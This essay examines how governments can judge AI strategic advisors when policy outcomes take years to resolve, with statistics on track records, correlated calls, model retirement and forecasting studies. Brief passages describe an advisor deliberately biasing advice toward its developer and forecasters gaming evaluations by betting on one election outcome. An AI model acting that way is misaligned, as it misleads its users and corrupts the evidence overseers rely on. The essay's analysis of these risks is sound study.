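# Slow policy feedback and trust in AI strategic advisors

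## What it takes to trust an AI advisor on strategy

An AI strategic advisor is an AI system that advises a government, company or other institution on what to do about a large question, such as whether to sign a treaty or regulate a new industry. Strategic advice has always been hard to judge, because its results take years to appear and are mixed with the effects of other events. With AI, there is the added difficulty that governments may want its help with very large decisions long before anyone has had time to find out how good that help is.

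Suppose a government must decide whether to hold back a powerful new AI system for a year, and its AI advisor recommends against the delay, a view that serious people hold. In a 2024 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a pause does far more good later on, when AI is close to automating its own development, and that an early voluntary pause may use up the chance of a later one. He also thought that having two years instead of two months for safety work then could matter enormously, so if that stage is already near, advice to delay looks sensible too.

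Suppose a government follows an AI advisor's recommendation to let a system be released rather than delay it for a year, and a year later nothing terrible has happened. The government still can't tell whether the advice was good. The system may have been harmless all along, it may have been dangerous and the country lucky, or the harm may still be two years off. If the government saved its political capital for a longer and more useful pause, the advice was excellent, but nobody will know that until the later pause happens. Time will settle some of these questions, but it will never show what would have happened if the government had delayed the release.

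A *resolved question* is one whose answer people now know, so they can score earlier answers to it. "Will the company release its next model before March?" resolves in March. The answer then serves as *ground truth*, an independently established correct answer used to score advice. "Should the government delay?" has no resolution date. *Feedback delay* is the time between a piece of advice and when someone can judge its result. *Confounding* is the mixing of a decision's effect with the effects of everything else that changed. If accidents fall in the year after a new rule, the cause may be the rule, better tools or chance. *Proxy evidence* is early evidence used in place of the long-run outcome, such as using an advisor's accuracy on next month's events to assess its judgement about the next decade.

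*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A rapid takeoff lasts months to a few years. If takeoff lasts eighteen months and strategic advice takes five years to judge, the AI advisors developed during takeoff can't have a track record of such advice before takeoff ends.

Trust in an advisor also involves several things that can vary independently. Competence is how often the advisor's judgement is right. Honesty is whether it reports that judgement faithfully, even if the judgement is wrong. People's trust is how far they rely on the advisor, and *warranted trust* is the reliance that the available evidence about the advisor justifies, whether or not anyone relies on it. A competent advisor can still mislead on purpose. Shulman's example of the honesty problem is a government that asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and receives a recommendation that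 favours OpenAI. Even if the system were brilliant at regulatory policy, the government would have reason to doubt the answer.

### Five kinds of evidence for a non-expert

A minister who receives such advice faces an old problem. In the *Charmides*, Plato asked how one person could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, turned this into the novice/expert problem, which asks whether a layperson can have good reason to believe one expert over a rival without becoming an expert. Examining the subject directly won't settle the matter for a layperson, who by definition lacks the knowledge to do so. Even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later challenge to Goldman's approach, grants that this method is extremely unpromising.

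Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert" that bear on AI. In the strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a field's main questions and the skill to reach true answers to new ones. In the weak sense, an expert only needs to know the existing evidence and what prominent people in the field think of it. A language model that has read most of the literature on arms control can easily show weak expertise, but a minister needs an advisor with the strong kind, because a strategic decision nearly always poses a new question.

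Goldman then listed five sources of evidence that a layperson might have. One is the arguments that the rival experts give. Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman called esoteric statements, which the layperson cannot check, so following the argument seldom settles the matter. But if one side rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the layperson has some evidence that the first side has greater expertise. Goldman warned that speed and smoothness are much weaker signs, because coaching produces them too. They are weaker still with language models, which can produce quick and polished answers whether or not they are right.

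Agreement from other experts seems more solid, and Goldman showed with a short piece of probability theory when it is. Let *H* be the claim that delay is the right choice, *X* the event that one advisor endorses *H*, and *Y* the event that another does. The two endorsements together should multiply the layperson's odds on *H* by

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X, H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}$$

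The left-hand fraction is the strength of the evidence from one endorsement alone, and the right-hand fraction is how much the other adds. If *Y* always follows *X*, it does so just as reliably when *H* is false as when it is true, so the right-hand fraction equals 1 and the second endorsement adds no evidence.

An invented example shows how much the independence of advisors matters. A minister starts at even odds on a claim, and her advisor endorses it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The advisor's endorsement raises her confidence to 80%. If a second advisor, equally good and fully independent, agrees, her confidence rises to about 94%. If the second advisor instead echoes the first's endorsement 95% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false, its agreement raises her confidence to only about 83%.

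Goldman's illustration was a guru with slavish followers who are the guru's intellectual clones. Copies of one AI model fit that description almost literally. Models from different companies are better, but they learned from much the same text. Goldman noted a similar problem among people who work in the same field, who usually share influences even when they don't copy each other. Shulman was more hopeful. He argued that if people of every party, country and religion each train a system for predictive accuracy, and all the systems give the same answer, outsiders have a powerful signal that the answer is right. That seems correct for errors that come from the builders' politics, but agreement is less reassuring when the error could be in historical material that every builder used.

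A layperson can also consult third parties who rate experts, including those who grant credentials. For AI, the equivalents are evaluators and auditors. Goldman pointed out that credentials rest on agreement, since established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that those authorities consider fundamental. A rating is therefore about as reliable as the raters' own understanding of the subject, and in strategy someone would first have to show that the raters understand it.

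Evidence about interests and biases is often easier to get. Goldman cited a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The ChatGPT case is another example. But this evidence mostly gives reasons to reduce trust, since an advisor with no stake in a decision may still know nothing about it.

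That leaves the advisor's track record, which compares past forecasts or recommendations with what happened. Goldman thought this might be the layperson's best source of evidence. He argued that laypeople can judge a record of past answers even if they couldn't judge those answers when they were given, because a statement can be beyond their reach at one time and within it at another. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there can check by looking up. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things well in advance has shown an ability that even people who don't understand it can recognise.

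This solution suits strategic advice badly, and the long wait is only part of the reason. Everyone can eventually see whether the eclipse happened, but it may never be clear whether "it was right not to delay," because that claim compares what happened with something that did not happen. A minister can score the smaller predictions inside the advice, such as when a rival company will release its own system or whether a committee will finish its review in time. The recommendation depends on those predictions but also on the comparison, and there is no date when the comparison will be settled.

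### What experience can teach

People might rely on an advisor's experience instead of a formal record, as they do when they trust a veteran diplomat's instincts. Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had long admired the intuitions of firefighters and nurses, agreed on two conditions for trusting such instincts in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning observable signs that are in fact associated with what happens next. The person must also have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through practice and good feedback.

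Fire commanders meet both conditions. A burning building probably gives early signs that it will collapse, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. A stock trader does not meet the regularity condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein concluded that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so it is of little use in telling these cases apart.

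Strategic policy does badly on both conditions, regularity and the chance to learn. They cited Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasting, in which experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts. They argued that large historical developments are too complex to forecast, which makes the task impossible. Feedback is also scarce and slow. While a fire commander sees within the hour whether the roof holds, a policy advisor may see only a handful of comparable decisions in a career, each with results that take years to appear and are thoroughly confounded by other events.

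Worse, in some environments people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retold the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. Strategic advice can also bring about what it predicts. An advisor warns that a rival state is about to race ahead, the government speeds up, the rival speeds up in response, and the warning is recorded as a success.

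Kahneman and Klein thought that most professions have "fractionated expertise", meaning real skill at some tasks and not at others. Auditors, for example, can be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. A policy advisor might likewise be excellent at predicting how long a regulator will take to approve something and poor at judging whether the approval makes the country safer. A good record of predicting approval times is therefore weak evidence of good judgment about safety.

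Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern human intuition, and an AI system might well do better than people in the same environment. Their article cites Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about twenty studies, in which simple statistical formulas beat clinicians in almost every comparison while using less information. So people may fail to use available cues. Shulman similarly argued that such questions are knowable to some degree, because some people forecast political and social events better than others, which could not be true if there were nothing to know. Kahneman and Klein's word "impossible" is therefore probably too strong for much of policy. The need for feedback is harder to avoid. A system can draw on far more history than any diplomat, but as Shulman also said, the world has only one history, and its large events are so entangled that they yield few independent cases.

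### Why AI sharpens the problem

AI is improving fastest where feedback is good, and several writers on AI have worried that other areas will fall behind. One influential example is Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. ("Epistemics" here means how people and institutions find out what is true.) Finnveden distinguished using AI to understand the world, as in forecasting, policy development and geopolitical strategy, from using it to build technology, as in coding, biology or robotics. He argued that building usually has better feedback loops, is easier to model with mathematical precision, splits more easily into specialised parts, and suffers less from political bias, though he allowed exceptions to each of these. He feared that AI could speed up dangerous technologies faster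 than it improves anyone's judgement about what to do with them.

He said that AI systems can write, answer and score huge numbers of questions about events in tomorrow's newspaper. For events up to a year away there is less material, but enough to learn which styles of reasoning work. Beyond a year he expected no ground-truth data to train on, so developers would have to fall back on human feedback, guided by what had worked at shorter range. This plan relies on proxy evidence, and its success depends on how well lessons carry over from months to years.

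Shulman asked how the people who would benefit from AI advice can know that they can trust it when the stakes are high, even if AI systems become capable of giving very good advice. In the hard sciences, he observed, fraud and wishful thinking are eventually tested by whether a technology works. But on many political questions, the best answer is still a probability even after all the data are in. Someone with an agenda can then treat a 70% likelihood as a certainty or dismiss it, and no experiment will show that they are wrong.

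Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) updated the worry for a time when AI does much of the research and software development. Anyone with enough computing power could then build strong advisory tools quickly. The remaining bottlenecks would include computing power, whether people adopt and trust the right tools, and whether anyone can evaluate the tools against ground truth. Coding agents became so good partly because code is easy to test. Human judges can evaluate work that is harder to test, but they become disproportionately expensive once machines do everything else, and they may reward what sounds convincing. The article's main concerns are that powerful tools could steer people away from the truth without anyone noticing, and that early trust in a poor tool could become hard to dislodge. It presents forecasting in general as less of a problem, because scores are available,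 but makes an exception for very long-run forecasts, which have a definite right answer that nobody can learn in time.

### When deference is justified

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) rejects AI preemptionism, the view that users should let an AI system's verdict *replace* their own reasons if the system is reliably better than they are. The view comes from the philosophical debate about human authorities, and its rationale is that mixing in inferior judgement can only lower accuracy. The paper objects that an AI system may lack information the user has, while its general success leads the user to assume that it has taken everything into account. The system can also shape what users see, so that they never notice when it has gone wrong. And if it gives a verdict without explanation, users give up their own reasons and get none in return.

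Lange instead proposes a total-evidence view, in which the user treats the AI's output as one weighty reason among others. The user defers by default, but should withhold or revisit deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there are signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. This approach requires that the system has been shown to be reliable, and Lange expects few current systems to meet that standard easily. Narrow medical-imaging systems that have undergone rigorous clinical validation come closest.

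Under the condition about validated domains, the minister should not simply defer to the advisor on the one-year delay, because nobody has validated any system on advice of that kind. She may still weigh the advisor's arguments alongside her own. This seems right, but the view only covers how to treat an advisor that has already shown its reliability. It offers no way to show reliability when outcomes are missing, which is the harder problem.

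A policymaker also has to rely on someone. Under the definition Lange adopts, an advisor can be an authority without being nearly always right, as long as it is in a substantially better position than the person asking. It is hard to prove that any advisor meets this standard, even though it may seem low given how poorly human experts have done at long-range political forecasting. If officials and the AI are both only a little better than chance, the gap between them is small, and detecting a small gap takes many scored forecasts.

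## How many outcomes a track record needs

Suppose the minister's officials make the right call on major policy questions 60% of the time, and a company offers her an AI advisor that it says is right 70% of the time. Those ten extra percentage points would matter a lot. To check the company's claim, she has the advisor record its call on every major question and waits to see how many turn out right. Nobody knows the real rates, but these illustrative ones are enough to work out how long she will wait.

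### From one call to seventeen years

The minister has to judge whether the advisor is right 70% of the time, as the company claims, or 60% of the time, which is no better than her officials. A right call is 0.7/0.6 times as likely at 70% accuracy as at 60%, so it multiplies the odds that the company's claim is true by about 1.17. A wrong call multiplies those odds by 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

Multiplying gets awkward over many calls, so statisticians take logarithms and add. In natural logarithms, whose unit is the *nat*, a right call adds 0.154 to the case for the advisor and a wrong call takes away 0.288. One wrong call therefore cancels nearly two right ones. If the advisor really is right 70% of the time, each call adds on average

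$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4}\approx 0.0216\text{ nats}$$

which is very little. If the minister starts at even odds and wants odds of 20 to 1 (roughly 95% confidence), she needs ln 20, or about 3 nats. Dividing 3 by 0.0216 gives about 139 calls. At ten major calls a year, the advisor takes about 14 years to make them. If each call takes three years to resolve (many policies take longer), the last result comes in after about 17 years.

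That figure is also an average, so the minister could need more. After 139 calls, an advisor whose true accuracy is 70% has only about an even chance of having reached odds of 20 to 1. There is about one chance in ten that its record will fit 60% accuracy better than 70%. For a 95% chance of reaching 20 to 1, she needs about 475 calls, which takes about 50 years.

She can speed this up by asking the advisor how sure it is. Suppose it is confident on half of its calls and right on 90% of those, but right on only 50% of the rest, which still makes 70% overall. A weaker advisor might be right 70% of the time when confident and 50% otherwise, or 60% overall. The unsure calls don't help her tell the two apart, but their accuracy on the confident calls differs enough that she needs only about 52 calls in total, or about eight years. This is a good reason to demand probabilities along with recommendations.

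The calls must also be ones that skill can improve. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists two relevant main requirements for good test questions. Better research and judgement should consistently lead to better answers, which rules out questions about die rolls or whether Apple's share price will pass some level on a given day. Questions should also resolve within a reasonable time. Strategic questions usually take too long to resolve, and some, such as whether a very close vote will pass, may be almost as unpredictable as die rolls. If half of the minister's ten yearly calls are coin tosses for any advisor, collecting enough useful calls takes 28 years instead of 14.

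Short tests of people have the same limit. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), an experiment on forecasting with help from language models, used a brief set of warm-up questions to split participants into a more skilled half and a less skilled half. The researchers acknowledged that the test was too short to identify the consistently excellent forecasters.

### Calls that go wrong together

The calculation assumes that the 139 calls are independent, but strategic calls rarely are. If an advisor underestimates how fast AI is improving, it will probably be wrong about export controls, employment and military budgets in the same few years. The minister would count a dozen wrong calls that all came from one mistake. A lucky guess about AI progress would inflate the advisor's record by just as much.

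*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster works out each probability under both winners and averages them. A forecaster that assumes one winner will do very badly or very well, so if many forecasters compete, the one with the best score has probably assumed the right winner. Paleka and colleagues say it's unclear whether current language models make such bets, because the models' answers aren't very consistent. But the minister could be misled even if no advisor games the test. If twenty companies offer her advisors with different biases and she picks the one with the best record, she may well pick one whose bias happened to match the events it was tested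 on.

Statisticians handle this with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent results that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of any two calls, so that ρ is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the advisor always gets both right or both wrong. With *n* calls, the variance of the share it gets right is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. The effective number of calls is therefore approximately

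$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Even a correlation of 0.005 raises the requirement from 139 calls to about 453, or 45 years of calls. At a correlation of 0.05, the effective number of calls never exceeds 1/0.05, or 20, however many the advisor makes. Twenty effective calls would on average move the minister from even odds to only about 1.5 to 1, so she never reaches 20 to 1.

The size of the advisor's advantage matters just as much. This table shows how many calls it takes, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that an advisor's accuracy is the figure in the left column rather than 60%.

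| Advisor's accuracy | Independent calls | Calls if ρ = 0.005 | Calls if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 567 | never | never |
| 70% | 139 | 453 | never |
| 80% | 33 | 39 | never |
| 90% | 14 | 15 | 44 |

So a track record can reveal an exceptionally good advisor fairly quickly, but it is poor at revealing one only somewhat better than the officials. It isn't clear that anyone can be right about strategy 90% of the time. The human experts in Tetlock's study came nowhere near such an advantage in long-range forecasts, though an AI system might.

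An AI advisor can serve thousands of institutions at once, but this may add few independent calls to its track record. All the calls come from the same model at the same moment in history, so they share its blind spots, and the same election or recession can affect many of them. If the advisor made 1,000 independent calls a year instead of ten, it would make 139 in about seven weeks, and the minister would then wait only for the three-year delay.

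Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. The forecast dates have to differ between periods, as well as the resolution dates, so that a given election is an open question in only one of them. The formula above has a ceiling because it treats every pair of calls as equally correlated. If only calls within the same period are correlated, the ceiling disappears and the effective number of calls grows with each new period. However, a live record gains periods only as time passes, and some events are so large that calls on separate topics are still correlated. Paleka and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, which would affect almost any question about the real world.

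### Ruling out rare disasters

The minister may worry more about rare, serious errors than about average accuracy. An advisor could be right 90% of the time and still, once in a hundred decisions, recommend something that starts a war. To be 95% confident that serious errors occur in under 1% of decisions, she needs a record of at least 299 independent decisions without one. If the rate were exactly 1%, the chance of such a record would be 0.99 to the power 299, or just under 5%. At ten decisions a year, that takes 30 years, plus three for the outcome of the last decision to become clear. If one serious error occurs along the way, she needs 473 decisions in total. To show a rate under 0.1% with the same confidence, she would need 2,995 decisions without a serious error.

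Engineers have debated the same arithmetic for driverless cars. A well-known RAND Corporation study found that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines how far prior knowledge could shorten that test. In its method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor doesn't need a full set of prior beliefs. She states only what she can defend, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver, and then calculates with the least favourable beliefs that fit the statement. The car then needs 69 million miles, but if her prior confidence is only 10%, it needs 476 million, more than in the RAND study.

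The same formula works for the minister's 1% limit. If she is already 90% confident that the advisor makes serious errors in no more than one decision in 10,000, she needs 76 decisions without a serious error. If she is only 10% confident of that, she needs 517.

But it's hard to see where the 90% could come from. For a car, Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the vehicle, which engineers can verify by conventional means even if they can't verify the machine-learning parts. The closest equivalent for strategic advice is a person who must approve each recommendation, and that person may not recognise a disastrous one either. Unlike a car crash, a bad decision may take more than three years to show, so a clean record may include bad decisions whose effects haven't appeared yet.

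### Separating the advice from everything else

All of this assumes that someone can eventually say whether a call was right, but people will often disagree about policy advice. If the judges who score the calls get one in five wrong at random, an advisor that is right 70% of the time will appear to be right 62% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time will appear to be right 56% of the time. The apparent gap shrinks from ten points to six, and the minister needs about 405 independent calls instead of 139. An error rate of one in five may be plausible for policy advice, since Paleka and colleagues cite a rate of 1% to 5% for questions generated from news articles, which are far simpler to score than whether a treaty was wise.

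The minister also wants to know whether *following* the advice makes things go better, and that is a question about cause and effect. The cleanest way to answer it is to randomise. Half of a large group of institutions follow the advisor, half carry on as before, and researchers compare how the two groups do. With *n* institutions in each group, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. At the usual 5% significance level, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting an effect (80% *power*) if it is about 2.8 times the standard error. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, that means

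$$n\approx 2\left(\frac{2.8}{0.2}\right)^2\approx 390$$

cases in each group, or about 780 altogether. An effect of that size would move a middling case up to about the 58th percentile, which is modest for one institution but valuable across a whole government.

A country might find 780 schools or town councils for such a trial, but there aren't that many comparable governments deciding whether to delay an AI system, and few would accept random assignment. Without randomisation, adding cases doesn't correct for differences between the ministries that adopt the advisor and those that don't. If better-run ministries are more likely to adopt it, they might have done 0.2 standard deviations better anyway. Researchers would then attribute an effect of 0.2 to useless advice, and ten times as many cases would only make them more confident in that wrong estimate.

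### Models retire before policies resolve

Even if the minister is willing to wait the 17 years, the advisor will be gone by then, or at least no longer one that anyone would choose. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of language-model capability. In July 2026, it published an analysis of how long each model had led the index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Since then, 17 models have led, for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change hands about 22 times before a single three-year call resolved.

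That slightly exaggerates the turnover. Epoch AI counted any rise in the score as a change of leader, and some of those rises were within the margin of error. A policy office also doesn't need to switch advisors every time a rival scores slightly higher. Developers' retirement schedules are a better measure, because they determine when a customer has to switch.

OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after its release, and GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027, less than seventeen months after its release. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists January 22, 2027 as the retirement date for Claude Opus 4.5, fourteen months after release. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year. Anthropic commits only to keeping its newest models available until about a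 year after release, and it promises at least 60 days' notice. Customers who get a model through another company may lose it sooner. *Scheduled for Retirement*, a list from the hosting provider T-Systems, shows Claude Fable 5 leaving its service on November 30, 2026, less than six months after release.

So if an office had asked any of these models, on the day of its release, a question that would take three years to resolve, the model would have been out of general service long before the answer came. A government could pay to keep one running. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights (their learned numbers). Anthropic has also kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available, but says it can't do so for all of them because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

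Obsolescence is probably a bigger obstacle than money. A government that keeps its tested advisor for 17 years will be taking advice from a system that is 17 years out of date, while its rivals use newer ones. If it switches, it gets a much more capable advisor with no track record. The faster AI improves, the more the government gives up by staying with the old one.

### Passing the record to a successor

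The minister may wonder whether some of the old model's record can count toward the new one. Zhao and colleagues worked this out for cars. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver, and engineers replace it with version B. If they are certain that B is no worse than A, A's whole record counts for B, and B needs no further miles. If they have a 1% doubt, B needs about 19 million miles of its own, and if they have a 20% doubt, it needs about 170 million.

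B needs more miles than A did, even though A's record is available as evidence. One reason is that the case for A began with 90% confidence that A was extremely safe, whereas the assessor believes only that B is probably no worse than A. A's clean record could also mean that A was exceptionally good and B is not. So once there is real doubt about B, a longer clean record for A can eventually increase the number of miles B needs.

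The formula gives similar proportions for the minister's advisor. If the old model has advised on 76 decisions without a serious error, and the minister has a 1% doubt that the new one is at least as good, she needs about 20 further decisions. With a 20% doubt, she needs about 190, which would take 19 years. The number depends mostly on how sure she can be that the new model is no worse.

Both companies advise customers to test a replacement before they switch, and OpenAI suggests running the same requests through both models and comparing the outputs. That works well for software, where a customer can see which output is better. With strategic advice, the comparison mostly shows how often the two models agree. Suppose the old advisor was right on 70% of yes-or-no calls and the new one agrees with it on 90% of them. The new one's accuracy could then be anywhere from 60%, if it is wrong wherever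 they differ, to 80%, if it is right wherever they differ. Since the officials' accuracy is also 60%, even 90% agreement can't show that the new model is better than they are. Finding out would require scoring the calls on which the two models differ, which nobody can do yet.

Some of the old model's record might carry over to the new one because the same company trained both in the same way. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes using data from earlier versions to support a reliability claim for machine-learning software as probably infeasible, because people can't explain well enough how the models work. Models trained by the same method can also differ in accuracy. If their average accuracy is 70%, with a standard deviation of five points between models, the next one could easily fall anywhere from 60% to 80%. Scoring more calls by the old models won't narrow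 that range. Someone would have to score many models to learn how much they vary, and developers keep changing the method in the meantime.

A fixed procedure is more promising. An office could require every piece of advice to go through the same steps, such as collecting comparable past cases, arguing both sides and averaging the answers of three models, and replace the models as new ones appear. The track record would then belong to the procedure. The statistical formulas in Meehl's review are the extreme case, since a formula never changes and so keeps its whole record. When the procedure depends mostly on a language model's output, much less of the record carries over to a new model. The office could measure how much by running the procedure with several models and comparing the accuracy. If accuracy barely changes, the office can safely keep the record when it switches models, but it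 also shouldn't expect much benefit from a far better model, and that benefit was the reason for wanting AI advice.

An advisor's track record can count for less when conditions change, even if the advisor doesn't. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studies an unchanged driverless car that moves from winter to summer traffic in the same city. In its numerical example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, yet 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. If the car already has 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter ones raises the assessor's confidence from about 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds little. An advisor with a good record on trade policy in ordinary years would face a much bigger change if it had to advise on AI policy during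 a takeoff, and it's hard to imagine anyone being 90% confident that the new questions were no harder.

The other option is to trust an organisation. People go on trusting a central bank or a weather service as its staff come and go, partly because they trust it to choose good successors. An organisation that selects AI advisors could earn the same kind of trust, but its record consists of its choices of advisor, and it makes few of them. Suppose one organisation picks a good advisor 90% of the time and another does so 60% of the time. Starting from even odds on which of the two is choosing, five good choices in a row move the odds to about 7.6 to 1 in favour of the better one. But confirming that all five choices were good takes a scored record for each of the five advisors.

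An organisation that supplies AI advisors will still exist when the outcomes of a retired model's predictions are known, so it can lose money or its licence over advice from years earlier. This gives it a reason to be careful but doesn't make it competent. A government could use this incentive by withholding part of the fee until the outcome of each prediction is known. To settle the payments, it would also need a dated list of the predictions, which few institutions now keep.

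## What history shows about slow policy feedback

Some long-range forecasts made decades before AI should be old enough to score today, but in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it difficult to learn much from old forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more when choosing grants. A well-designed experiment would have taken at least ten years, so Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts instead and commissioned a new study of them.

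### Old forecasts that nobody can score

Many of the forecasts were too vague. One from 1964 predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but gave no accuracy threshold for "reliable". Another from the same year predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

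A precise forecast can still be hard to check if the data are missing. In 1967, someone predicted that the US would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. Researchers checking the forecast found two sources for the true figure, but the two disagreed substantially, and one counted people from age 15.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence, but very badly if they claimed 90%. There was also usually no baseline, a simple method such as extending the current trend, to show how hard the questions were. Without one, a forecaster can build an impressive record from easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion.

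Muehlhauser gave three more reasons. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since the people who ran or funded even the best-known exercises seem never to have followed up on them. Most studies couldn't show why some forecasters did better, because they hadn't assigned forecasting methods at random. And old forecasts may be too different from the ones decision-makers need now. For example, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote theirs quickly, often about things with no history to extrapolate from.

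A government using an AI advisor could avoid most of these problems by requiring precise, dated predictions with probabilities and comparing them with a simple baseline. But it would still have to wait to find out whether the predictions were right. Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's study of political experts, which Kahneman and Klein relied on, came closest to what he needed, but most of the "long-term" forecasts Tetlock had scored by then were for only three to five years ahead.

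### Twenty-five years to score a forecast

Some of Tetlock's forecasters had also answered questions about the next 10 and 25 years, and the last of those forecasts could not be scored until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Thirteen people had made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of about twenty countries was to test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power. The 1997 group also estimated how likely various national borders were to change. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of being right even 25 years ahead.

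The table gives the results as *Brier scores*. A Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The base-rate column shows the score for giving every country or border the same probability, equal to how often the change happened. No forecaster could have known that frequency in advance, so it is a hard baseline to beat.

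| Subject and span | Always predicting no change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

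Forecasts on both subjects were less accurate over longer periods, and the error grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Even at 25 years, the nuclear experts did far better than guesswork. On average they gave a 72% chance to the countries that did go nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. This is good evidence that long-range political forecasting is sometimes possible. But the border experts did no better than the non-experts, so a minister can't assume that experts on a strategic subject will forecast it better than non-experts.

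The nuclear result also rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and the last two count twice because both groups of forecasters considered them. The researchers' main comparison of experts with non-experts treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and time span as separate cases, which probably makes the experts' advantage look more certain than it is. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged the study's other weaknesses, including small samples and forecasts made at about one country a minute. This limited evidence became available 34 years after the earliest forecasts.

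### Records from working institutions

Shorter forecasts yield far more data. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts made between March 2005 and December 2011 by fifteen Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. Each forecast had a numerical probability, and none extended much more than a year ahead. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged what had happened.

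The analysts did very well. Their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always giving the base rate, and they were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their probabilities were typically about 13 percentage points away from the true frequencies, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. When they said 75%, for example, about 90% would have been closer.

*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up that drew on 3,622 forecasts, found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the analysts' skill. That explanation had seemed possible because one forecast, for example, was that two countries were very unlikely to start a war in the next six months. In the follow-up, the forecasts that reports presented as key judgements were as good as the rest.

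A bigger limitation for the minister is that Mandel and Barnes didn't score conditional forecasts, which take the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". These made up 15% of the 3,881 judgements they collected. Strategic advice depends on such forecasts, and the ones about the option the minister rejects will never get a score.

Vague wording made forecasts hard to score here too, even though the analysts were writing for policymakers. The coders couldn't determine the outcomes of about a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities. Giving those cases partial scores raised the Brier score only to 0.090, so they don't change the main finding.

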